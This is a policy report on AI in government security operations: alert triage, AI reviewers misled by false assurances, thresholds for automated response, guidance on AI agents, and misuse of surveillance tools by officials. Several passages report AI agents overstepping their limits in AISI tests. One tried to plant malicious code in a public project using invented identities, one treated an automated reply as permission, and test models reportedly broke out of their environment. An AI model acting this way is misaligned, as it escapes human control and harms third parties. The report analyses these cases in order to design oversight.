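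Airports address the same problem by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted targets helped people detect rare ones in laboratory searches. The same paper says that airport screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

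An agency would have to test whether the benefit seen with X-ray images carries over to logs. The Office could add five planted attacks a day to its sample of closed alerts, which would take 40 minutes to review. After four weeks, it would have 140 results. If analysts had caught 80% of the planted attacks, their true detection rate would probably be between about 73% and 87%. A supervisor must know which cases are planted so that no one locks a real employee's account because of a test. The planted cases also need to vary, or analysts will learn to recognise them as tests.

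**Rotating analysts between tasks** might keep them alert, but none of these studies tested it. If each of the ten analysts changed task three times a shift and each handover took ten minutes, rotation would take up five hours a day, enough time to review about 37 alerts. The Office could test whether rotation is worthwhile by comparing how many planted cases analysts catch in the first and last hours of a long review session. If they catch as many in the last hour as in the first, the handovers are probably not worth the time.

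### Using a second AI as the reviewer

An agency short of analysts may want another AI to check the first one's work. A laboratory study from October 2026, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao), shows why that check may not be independent. Liu and Gao tested whether language models that look for security flaws in code notice when another tool's findings are wrong. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors, using 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version.

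In most audits, the model received the code and notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true, and others were false assurances that a safety check existed or false alarms that one was missing. Liu and Gao compared the effect of each false note with that of true notes about the same operations.

False assurances misled many of the models. One DeepSeek model found 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. In a follow-up, four of seven new models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. They even raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for and find the check.

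The DeepSeek model could usually detect false assurances, but it seldom checked them during audits, disputing only 28% of them compared with 80% of false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the claims in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms.

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably solve the problem. When the prompt presented assurances as claims to verify, accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new code it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Liu and Gao then had the model check every claim against the code in a separate step and showed the refuted claims to the auditing model. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs, accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance. The extra step doubled the number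 of calls to the model.

When one AI closes an alert as harmless with the note "closed, routine backup", the Office's second AI may accept that assurance, just as the models in the study accepted false notes. Before showing the second AI the verdict, the Office should ask it to check specific claims against the logs, such as whether a backup was running at the time. The study used short pieces of code and fabricated notes, so it does not show how often AI reviewers would make this mistake with alerts.

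AIDA provides more direct evidence on alert triage. In the main test, the part of AIDA that makes the final decision correctly overturned 31 of 1,247 proposed verdicts. All 31 alerts were false alarms, so this review saved analysts some work but did not catch any missed attacks. In the second test scenario, AIDA missed an attack because its first agent searched for a web path that had appeared only once and found only the original alert. The two agents that reviewed the case agreed with the first because they relied on the same incomplete evidence.

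An independent reviewer therefore needs to gather its own evidence. Tsegai and colleagues ran five simpler designs on the same alerts, and the best of them caught 60% of the attacks. Although all five used the same model, together they caught 88%, but they also escalated 14% of the harmless alerts. If the Office sent its analysts every alert that at least one such design escalated, they would receive nearly 1,500 a day and have about three minutes for each. The agency would also pay for five investigations of every alert.

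A second AI may still help find disagreements that a person should settle, but it is a poor substitute for that person. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Human review also depends on analysts who can investigate without the tool. On 14 October 2026, Wanda Jones-Heath, principal cyber adviser to the US Department of the Air Force, asked what happens to people's skills over time "if we let AI do all the work". According to MeriTalk, she said that operators must keep practising their jobs without AI and that a person must always make the decision. Her warning did not include any measurements of lost skill.

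Some analysts in the university study showed signs of depending on the assistant. After it went offline for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back, and one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." These analysts may have kept all their skills, because people also miss useful tools they could do without. Liu and Gao cite research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well, although they had learned the least. This suggests that new analysts may be at particular risk, because they could come to rely on the tool before they learn to investigate for themselves. The university's managers limited the assistant to experienced analysts, all of whom had worked there for at least six months.

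The Office can measure whether its analysts' unaided skills decline. Before introducing the triage tool, it could have each of the ten analysts work through a set of old cases without AI and record their speed and accuracy. Repeating this with 20 different cases a month would take about 33 hours of the team's time, or 1.4% of the total. If accuracy fell, the Office could schedule more work without the tool before an outage or an unfamiliar attack exposed the weakness. Junior analysts may need more of this practice, because the tool closes many of the simple alerts they would otherwise learn from.

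### Signs that review is only nominal

Many agencies say they require human oversight, but this does not show that their reviewers can catch mistakes. EY's *The dual imperative* (2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 200 federal IT decision-makers and influencers, 83% of whom said their agency requires human oversight of AI-driven cyber decisions. EY sells consulting services, and its report does not specify whether "oversight" means approval beforehand or monitoring afterwards. In the survey, 51% also called a lack of internal technical expertise a top barrier, so some agencies may require reviews their staff are poorly equipped to do.

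The easiest warning sign to measure is how quickly analysts close alerts. If analysts at the Office close most alerts within 20 seconds, they are probably not opening the logs. In the university study, the three most frequent users had median times of 8, 10 and 21 minutes between loading a ticket into the assistant and closing it. Those times include interruptions, so a long interval does not prove that someone reviewed the ticket carefully. An auditor should also check whether the analyst opened the underlying records.

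A near-zero override rate, meaning that reviewers almost never reject the AI's output, can be another sign. The university analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text on 91% of tickets, but their verdict matched the assistant's on only 67% and they kept its recommendation on 69%. This suggests they were exercising judgment, although no one independently checked whether they were right. They deleted the assistant's proposed action on 34 of 108 tickets but never added one it had left out. Reviewers who only soften a tool's advice may catch its false alarms but miss real threats that it dismisses.

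The right override rate depends on what people are reviewing. About 500 of the 594 alerts that the Office's AI leaves open are false, so analysts should dismiss most of them. In the random sample of closed alerts, they should almost never overturn the AI, because nearly all of those alerts are harmless. A low override rate in that sample could mean that the tool is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. The planted attacks test for inattention, because a reviewer who approves the closure of most of them is not reviewing properly.

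Another sign is a reviewer's note that cites no evidence. The note should identify a log entry or another fact that supports the decision, and it should add something to the AI's own summary. Auditors should also check for deleted statements of uncertainty. On 26 of the 108 university tickets, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. The analysts often had good reason, since they knew that students ran unusual software on the university's network. But if a report leaves out both the uncertainty and the reason for dismissing it, a manager who reads it later cannot tell that the case was ever in doubt.

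Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to refuse. If the Office's head of payments must approve each account lock within two minutes, or must explain refusals to a superior but not approvals, the easiest choice is to agree. The official who accepts the risk of the tool should therefore give reviewers written authority to reject its advice, delay a decision and ask for more evidence. An auditor can test this by asking when a reviewer last refused and what happened next. If the tool locks an account before the reviewer sees the case, the reviewer is monitoring the tool, even if the Office's procedure calls this approval.

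## Deciding which responses the tool may carry out alone

Requiring a person to approve every response would prevent many wrong actions but would give attackers more time. An agency therefore has to decide, for each kind of response, whether the tool may act without approval. The decision depends mainly on how easily the agency can undo the action and how many people a mistake would affect.

### From looking up a record to entering another network

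The table ranks the responses that the Licensing Office might automate, starting with the safest.

| Response | How the Office would undo it | Who a mistake affects |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich an alert with related records | Nothing to undo | The analyst who reads the result |
| Isolate a workstation from the network | Usually one command | One employee |
| Lock an account | Usually one command, but a missed payment stays missed | One employee or claimant |
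| Patch a server | Restore the old version, if the Office kept it | Everyone who uses the server |
| Shut a public service | Restart it and work through the backlog | Every claimant |
| Act on someone else's network | Often impossible | People with no connection to the Office |

The ranking is rough because harm depends on the target as well as the action. Locking out the only administrator who can reverse the tool's decisions may do more harm than installing a bad patch on a minor server. Even enriching an alert can cause harm if the tool sends a confidential file to an outside scanning service.

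The pressure to automate is growing fastest in patching. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to address vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026). ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies are working with companies on tools that patch systems as new flaws appear. At the conference it covered, however, one intelligence official said that uncoordinated changes by employees repeatedly cause IT problems. An AI agent that patches servers without following the agency's change procedures would add to these problems.

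Acting on another network is the most dangerous response because attackers often work through hijacked computers. The server attacking the Office may belong to a school or a clinic. The Office has no authority to disable it, and a military body with that authority could still harm the owner by disabling it.

### When acting at once pays

A simple calculation helps with the responses in the middle of the table. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Let *L* be the loss that the agency avoids by acting on a real alert at once instead of waiting for a person. The expected gain from acting automatically is:

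*p* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that wrongly isolating a workstation costs the Office $500 in lost work and technical support, while immediately isolating a compromised one prevents $20,000 of damage. One correct isolation offsets the cost of 40 wrong ones, so automatic isolation saves money on average if more than 2.4% of alerts are real. Suppose also that wrongly shutting down the benefits portal costs $2 million, while shutting it down during a real attack prevents $1 million of damage. The Office would need two correct shutdowns to offset the cost of each wrong one, so automatic shutdown would save money on average only if more than 67% of alerts were real.

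About 1% of the detector's raw alerts are real, rising to 16% after AI triage. The table shows the average gain or loss from acting on each alert.

| Response | Threshold | Raw alerts (1% real) | Triaged alerts (16% real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | 2.4% | Lose $295 | Gain $2,780 |
| Shut the benefits portal | 67% | Lose $1.97 million | Lose $1.52 million |

Triaged alerts justify isolating a workstation but not the other action, and raw alerts justify neither. This result depends heavily on the three inputs, each of which is easy to get wrong.

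The probability should come from past alerts of the same type, because an average of 16% may combine one type that is nearly always false with another that is usually real. Small samples can also mislead. If 16 of the last 20 alerts of one type were real, the true share could still be below 60%, which is too low to justify shutting the portal.

Several alerts can come from the same intrusion, so counting the avoided loss separately for each alert can overstate it. The Office gets 94 real alerts a day after triage. Suppose they come from only five intrusions, each of which could cause $20,000 of damage. Isolating workstations would then avoid $100,000 of damage a day, or about $1,060 per real alert. The threshold would rise to 32%, and even triaged alerts would no longer justify isolation. If each alert concerned a different workstation, acting on all of them would also cut off 500 employees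 a day by mistake, or 5% of the staff. The Office would do better to automate isolation only for types of alert that are real at least half the time.

The loss avoided also depends on how long a person would take to decide. Suppose the $1 million is the damage an attacker would do to the portal in the hour it takes to reach the head of payments. If a duty officer could decide in ten minutes and damage grew steadily, letting the tool act at once would save only about $170,000, and the threshold would rise to 92%. Faster approval can therefore be a good alternative to automation.

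Recent tests give some idea of how long defenders have to respond. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the better one, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). At that pace, a ten-minute wait for approval would do little harm if the defenders noticed the attack early. But the network had no security team responding, and the models' safeguards were off. Canadian officials have already seen real attackers gain privileged access in under three hours. Once an intruder starts to encrypt or delete files, ten minutes may be too long.

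A real outage suggests that the invented loss for the portal may be too low. In late 2026, an AI-powered attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of claimants still could not use many of its online benefit services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Neither that article nor Engadget reports whether the attackers disabled the services or the department took them offline. If shutting the Office's portal at once would avoid $10 million of damage instead of $1 million, the threshold would fall to 17%, just above the share of triaged alerts that are real. A person should decide when a plausible change in one estimate nearly reverses the answer.

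The Office may also be able to choose a smaller action, such as having the tool leave the portal open but block changes to claimants' bank details for an hour. If a wrong block cost $50,000 and a correct one avoided $800,000 in losses, the threshold would be about 6%. The NCSC similarly advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

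Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. If the Office locks any account after several suspicious logins, a stranger could lock out thousands of claimants by trying wrong passwords on their accounts. The alerts would be real, because someone would be attacking the portal, but the tool would cause most of the harm. Before automating a response, the Office should ask what an attacker could gain by triggering it.

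### When one mistake reaches every machine

The threshold treats each alert as a separate bet. It fails when one error triggers the same action on thousands of machines at once.

The security firm CrowdStrike caused an outage of this kind on 19 July 2024, although no AI decision was involved. It sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. The file had passed an automated check because of a bug in the check, and the computers crashed when they loaded the file. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

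CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. An AI tool that isolates or patches machines could cause similar damage, because it also needs powerful access to many computers and acts on them quickly.

Suppose a routine software update makes all of the Office's 10,000 workstations look infected, and the tool isolates every one. At $500 each, the mistake would cost $5 million. That figure holds only if the Office can restore each machine promptly. If the isolation also cut the connection the Office uses to release machines, technicians would have to visit them. Twenty technicians spending 15 minutes on each machine would need about 16 working days, and employees would wait eight days on average. If a lost day of work costs $400, the total would be about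 $31 million.

A test on thousands of separate alerts might never reveal this danger, because it measures how often the tool is wrong, not whether its mistakes happen together. The Office can instead limit how much the tool does before a person checks its actions. With a limit of ten isolations an hour, the same faulty update would cost $5,000 an hour until someone noticed. The limit would also slow the tool's response to a real outbreak that spread to 200 machines, so reaching the limit should alert a duty officer who can raise it.

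Three other precautions follow from the CrowdStrike outage. The Office should exempt from the tool's control the machines it would need to reverse the tool's actions. It should test any change to the tool on perhaps 100 workstations before applying it to the rest. It should also rehearse the recovery at scale, since a command that restores one machine may not restore thousands.

### What the US military plans

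Much of the pressure for automatic response comes from the US military. Some of its networks are exempt from the civilian rules on high-impact AI. According to MeriTalk, Brian Hermann, head of cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the Defense Department, wants to automate 75–80% of what defensive operators do each day. He argued that because adversaries are using AI, the department also needs AI tools that make some defensive decisions immediately, without a "man in the loop".

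Hermann proposed phasing in automated responses. At first, AI would write rules for responding to threats, and people would review and approve each rule. As operators gained confidence, some of these rules would take effect as soon as the AI proposed them. He said the department was not ready for AI to make such decisions independently at scale. It still had to work out how to accredit those decisions and how to stop adversaries from poisoning or hijacking the tools.

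His concern about speed is sound, because a faster attacker increases the loss from waiting and so lowers the threshold. But a mistake in approving a rule can do more damage than a mistake in approving a single action. If an analyst wrongly approves the isolation of one workstation, one employee may lose a day's work, while a bad rule could isolate every workstation it matches. The first phase therefore has some of the risk of the CrowdStrike outage, even though a person approves every rule. Reviewers would need to see how many machines a rule would have affected over the past month, as well as what it is meant to catch.

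Army Cyber Command has already begun assigning work to AI agents. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. The task force first built agents for a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since planned a whole team of agents to protect networks. The agents' missions include running, defending and attacking networks. MeriTalk (2026) reports that on 12 October the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop".

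That phrase suggests human approval, but Eubank's description is less clear. He said the agents check in with the human team daily, and that people check the agents' work and retrain them if necessary. A daily check could mean that people approve actions beforehand or only monitor them afterwards. He also said the command was still deciding which tasks agents could do on their own.

Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, which relays a report by DefenseScoop. The command trains them in a closed test environment and lets them do only basic work. Their good record is therefore reassuring about the present limits but is little evidence of what they would do with wider powers. Eubank wants to loosen the restrictions gradually, and said the main question was whether people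 were ready to let an agent take action.

Through Project Griffin, the Army is trying to build agents that act on threats themselves, within limits set by human operators, including by changing firewalls and patching flaws. The Army asked companies for an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that the Army received 108 proposals and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total.

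The requirements are sensible, but both manual controls have limits. A kill switch helps only if someone realises that the agent has gone wrong, and an undo function may restore a firewall setting but not the messages that the setting blocked during an emergency.

The published figures also do not show whether automatic action would do more good than harm. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that a prototype of Panoptic Junction, the Army's monitoring platform, had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity. An Army official later put the rate at roughly 90%. Both figures appear to measure the share of malicious activity that the platform detects, but the threshold for automatic action depends on precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The Army needs to know the platform's precision on its own networks before an agent acts on the alerts.

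### What six cyber agencies advise

The main official guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK helped to write it. It advises agencies but does not bind them. The six bodies group the risks into five categories:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, so an intruder who takes control of it gains that access too.
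- Design and configuration: for example, a system checks an agent's permissions only when it starts, and the agent keeps using permissions that should have ended.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as disabling security updates because it has been told to keep a server running.
- Structure: connected agents and tools pass errors to one another, and one agent's invented fact becomes the basis for another's decision.
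- Accountability: several agents contribute to a decision, and nobody can tell afterwards which one caused the mistake.

The agencies illustrate their warning against broad access with an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, destroying evidence. To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and issuing credentials for powerful actions only when it needs them. They also recommend that agents be unable to change their own permissions or write to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

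The agencies advise starting an agent on low-risk tasks, expanding its freedom gradually and reducing it again after failures. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

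This is good advice for limiting the damage an agent can do, but it gives little weight to the harm from delay. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would exclude most of Project Griffin, since changing military firewalls is sensitive work. Yet the NSA (2026), which is part of the Defense Department, says the guidance covers critical infrastructure, including the defence sector.

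The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and also requires human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a workstation changes its state, so the two rules conflict unless approving a type of action in advance counts as human approval. It probably does, because the guide also suggests that AI could run several response plans at machine speed during an attack while people oversee the high-impact decisions.

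In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their intended environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded that agents could still greatly strengthen cyber defence. It advised agencies to give agents more autonomy only as their confidence and testing improved, and to remain able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions.

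### Agents that exceeded their instructions

AISI's tests provide some of the most detailed government evidence on whether agents stay within their limits. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July evaluation in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks over 122 runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

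Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainers to accept it. One maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

AISI had made the conditions permissive to measure the models' full abilities. It had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and some that they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe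 that it could not complete the task by permitted means. Even so, some agents overstepped when they had all the instructions they needed.

AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring raised an alarm. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A kill switch would not have stopped the agents sooner unless someone had been watching them as they worked, so AISI is now adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside an agent's scope.

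On 28 September, AISI published results from simulations designed to look for similar behaviour. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again disabled Astra's cyber classifiers, but this time the targets were simulated too. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

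Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agency cannot rely on an approval step if the agent decides whether it has approval.

AISI gave the agents offensive tasks with important safeguards off, whereas a defensive tool that isolates workstations has a different goal and would normally keep its classifiers on. AISI also notes that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. An agency therefore cannot use the ten runs in 122 or the 29.2% to predict how often its own agent would exceed its limits. The tests do show that written instructions alone are a weak way to limit a capable agent. An agency needs controls that work even when the agent ignores its instructions,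 such as a network connection that cannot reach the internet.

### Limits the Office could set

An agency can set the tool's level of autonomy separately for each response. It can let the tool recommend an action, prepare one for a person to approve, or act alone while a person monitors it. Some products offer a countdown, after which the tool acts unless someone objects. The Office should treat this countdown option as automated response, because the tool can act before anyone has seen the case.

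With the invented costs, the Office might set these limits:

| Response | What the tool may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich an alert | Act alone | Can read records but not change them or send files outside |
| Isolate a workstation | Act alone, with an analyst monitoring | Only alert types that are real at least half the time; ten an hour; recovery machines exempt |
| Lock an employee's account | Act alone at night, ask for approval by day | Lock ends after an hour unless an analyst renews it; administrators exempt |
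| Lock a claimant's account | Ask for approval | The reviewer sees the next payment date |
| Patch a server | Test the patch on a copy, then ask for approval | One server first, with a saved version to restore |
| Shut the benefits portal | Recommend it; block bank-detail changes alone | The block ends after an hour; a duty officer can decide on a shutdown within ten minutes |
| Act on another network | Nothing | No credentials or software for doing so |

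The Office should enforce these limits in software that the agent cannot change. When a response needs approval, for example, the reviewer's login could release a credential that works once, for one named account. The agent then could not act on a reply it misunderstood. Locks that expire automatically are safer than locks that someone must remember to remove. But an intruder could wait for an hour-long lock to expire, so an analyst must review each lock before it does.

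Before letting the tool isolate workstations alone, the Office could require approval for its first 100 recommendations and investigate each case. If 60 of the alerts proved real, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%. That would be enough to justify isolation even at the higher threshold of 32%, but not shutting the portal. The Office should count the alerts that investigation confirmed rather than the recommendations that reviewers approved, because reviewers who trust the tool too much would make it look ready before it was.

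## Preventing misuse by officials

Limits on what an AI agent can do will not stop an official from using it for the wrong purpose, such as searching the Licensing Office's login records to find out who has been talking to a journalist.

Officials can misuse a security tool or its data in four main ways:

- putting restricted material into an outside AI service, as when an analyst pastes a log full of staff names into a public chatbot;
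- using security data for another purpose, such as watching staff or critics;
- searching for personal reasons, such as looking up a former partner;
- citing an AI output to justify a decision they have already made.

Controls that work well against carelessness, such as an official carelessly uploading a restricted file, can fail against a determined superior. An official who monitors critics usually knows what they are doing, and may be senior enough to switch off the safeguards.

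### The ChatGPT upload at CISA

The most prominent case of restricted material reaching an outside service involves Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA. In *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version*, published by Politico in January 2026, Sakellariadis cited four DHS officials in reporting that Gottumukkala had put sensitive contracting documents into public ChatGPT the previous summer. The officials said the uploads had set off several automated warnings meant to prevent theft or accidental disclosure of government material.

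The documents were marked "for official use only" but were not classified, according to The Independent's *Trump's head of cyber security uploaded 'sensitive' materials to a public ChatGPT*. In August 2025, senior DHS officials reviewed whether the upload had harmed government infrastructure. Their conclusion was unknown when the story appeared.

CISA replied that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place". A spokeswoman called his use "short-term and limited" and said it had ended in mid-July 2025. He and some other employees had temporary exceptions, while the agency blocked ChatGPT for everyone else. An unnamed official told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get access and then abused it.

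CISA therefore confirmed that he used ChatGPT and, in the statement as reported, did not deny the alleged upload. Whether he misused the service is disputed, and depends on whether the exception that let him use ChatGPT also let him give it marked documents. If it did, he acted within his authority and whoever approved the exception made the mistake. If it did not, the upload was misuse, even if he was only careless.

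In a letter of 5 February, Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, requested the records that could settle this: the basis for the approval, any guidance on its scope, the uploaded documents and an unredacted copy of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

At the end of February, DHS made Gottumukkala its director of strategic implementation, and Nick Andersen replaced him as acting head of CISA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026). The move does not show that DHS found he had done anything wrong. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) quotes a senior DHS official who praised his work at CISA and presented the new post as part of a broader plan by the department's secretary. Politico had also reported other controversies about him, including a failed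 polygraph test, which he disputes.

### Monitoring of government staff

Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described an alleged case of monitoring for political purposes in 2025. Two people said that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency had told managers that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to monitor staff. The tool supposedly searched Microsoft Teams for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source had heard the same. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used such a tool.

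The EPA's denials did not directly address whether it was monitoring written messages. After the story appeared, the agency said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it in making personnel decisions with DOGE. That statement did not directly address surveillance. In a separate statement reported in The Guardian's *Federal Workers Fear Musk’s ‘Efficiency’ Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, a spokesperson dismissed claims of recording as "fake news" and said the agency was not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries.

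An EPA employee told the Guardian that managers had warned staff about AI scanning. This is further evidence that managers gave the warning, but not that the tool existed, since the managers may only have repeated what appointees told them. PEER (2026), a group that supports public employees in environmental work, asked the EPA in March 2026 for any keyword lists, configuration files and reports scoring employees on measures such as "ideological neutrality". PEER said the agency had still not given detailed information about how it configured its AI systems or whether it used them in personnel decisions. The AI scanning remains an allegation that has been partly denied.

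According to one of Reuters' sources, a manager told staff to be careful about what they said, typed and did. Even if the tool never existed, an employee who believed the warning might stop reporting safety problems in writing. If the EPA did use such scores for discipline, that use would be high-impact under M-25-21.

A later case at the FBI is better documented, but there is no evidence of misuse. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the FBI’s New Push to Track Leaks and Monitor Employees*, an opinion piece, quotes the bureau's 2027 budget request, which describes a system for "capturing and analyzing all employee activity" and analytics to detect unusual behaviour on every device the bureau manages. The FBI awarded a five-year, $7 million contract for the software in December 2025. It also wants another $7 million for hidden marks in documents and emails that could trace a leak to an employee, even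 from a photograph of a screen.

The monitoring programme's stated purpose is to find insider threats, and an agency that holds secrets has good reason to do so. But records that could identify an agent who sold secrets to a foreign government could also identify one who told a reporter about the director's conduct. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, whether he had ordered polygraph tests to find the sources of stories about himself. Patel replied that the bureau had had an internal leak review process for 30 years and that career staff ran it. Although the monitoring programme is confirmed to exist, there is no proof that officials have misused it.

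### Personal searches before AI

Officials misused search tools long before language models. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described twelve proven cases since the start of 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's communications surveillance. At least seven involved a current or former partner. One employee monitored a number she had found in her husband's phone because she suspected him of being unfaithful. Another targeted the phone numbers of nine women over about five years and listened to their calls.

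Others gave reasons that sounded more work-related. On his first day with access, a military member searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and later said he had wanted to practise. Another searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language.

The letter does not classify the cases by how they came to light, but its descriptions allow a count:

| How the misuse came to light | Cases | How long it took |
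|---|---|---|
| Review of search logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same year in the others |
| Report from the compliance office | 1 | About a year or less |
| The person's own admission, or a polygraph | 5 | From the same year to seven years |
| Tip from a colleague | 1 | About five years after it began |
| Not stated | 1 | Not stated |

Log reviews seem to have improved over the decade. Log reviews or the compliance office uncovered five of the six cases involving misuse in 2005 or later, but none of the cases known to be earlier. The numbers are small, though, and some later misuse may still have been undiscovered in 2013. One man admitted to a 2004 search only in 2011, when he was about to take a polygraph. Three cases surfaced because of a polygraph, which an ordinary licensing agency would not normally give its staff.

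Punishment was often light or late. Seven of the twelve people resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them, and the letter records no criminal conviction.

These cases show that trained and vetted staff will sometimes use surveillance tools for private reasons, even when written rules forbid it. The letter includes only the misuse that investigators found and could prove, so it does not indicate how common misuse was.

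### Citing an AI output after the decision

An official who has already decided to suspend an employee may look for an AI output to support the decision. None of the cases at CISA, the EPA, the FBI or the NSA is a documented example of this. Such misuse is hard to prove, because a case file may look the same whether the official consulted the tool before or after deciding.

Language models make it easier for officials to get the answer they want because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a manager at the Licensing Office asks an assistant whether an employee's logins suggest data theft, and the assistant returns "high risk" in one run out of five. If the runs are independent, the manager has a 67% chance of getting that answer at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. The manager can then attach a "high risk" answer to the file and discard the rest.

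Rewording the question can have the same effect. "List the reasons to suspect this person" may get a different answer from "Is there evidence that this person stole data?" An investigator would need a record of every attempt, with its time and exact wording, to see what the manager had done. The official should also record their own reasons and evidence before asking the tool, so that a reader can later tell whether the output changed anything.

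### What AI changes

AI makes it easier to search everyone's data. The NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI tools can speed up work that takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). This helps legitimate investigations, but it speeds up improper ones just as much.

Suppose the Licensing Office's 10,000 employees each send 20 chat messages a day. If a person needed ten seconds to read each one, reading all 200,000 would take about 556 hours, or a full day's work for about 70 people. If a language model could read a thousand messages for ten cents, reading them all would cost $20 a day.

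The change is smaller than these figures suggest, because keyword search has been inexpensive for decades and can already scan every message for the director's name in seconds. But it returns routine messages as well as hostile ones, and it misses sarcastic remarks that don't name anyone. A language model can search for messages that express a particular attitude, even when they contain no obvious keyword. Officials can also ask it to produce names, whereas most of the NSA staff needed a name, number or address to begin with.

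Some of those names will be wrong. Suppose 20 of the Office's employees have spoken to a journalist, and a model flags 18 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The list would contain about 118 people, of whom about 100 would not have spoken to one. A manager who wants someone to blame may not check the names, and some of the 18 may have had a legal right to speak.

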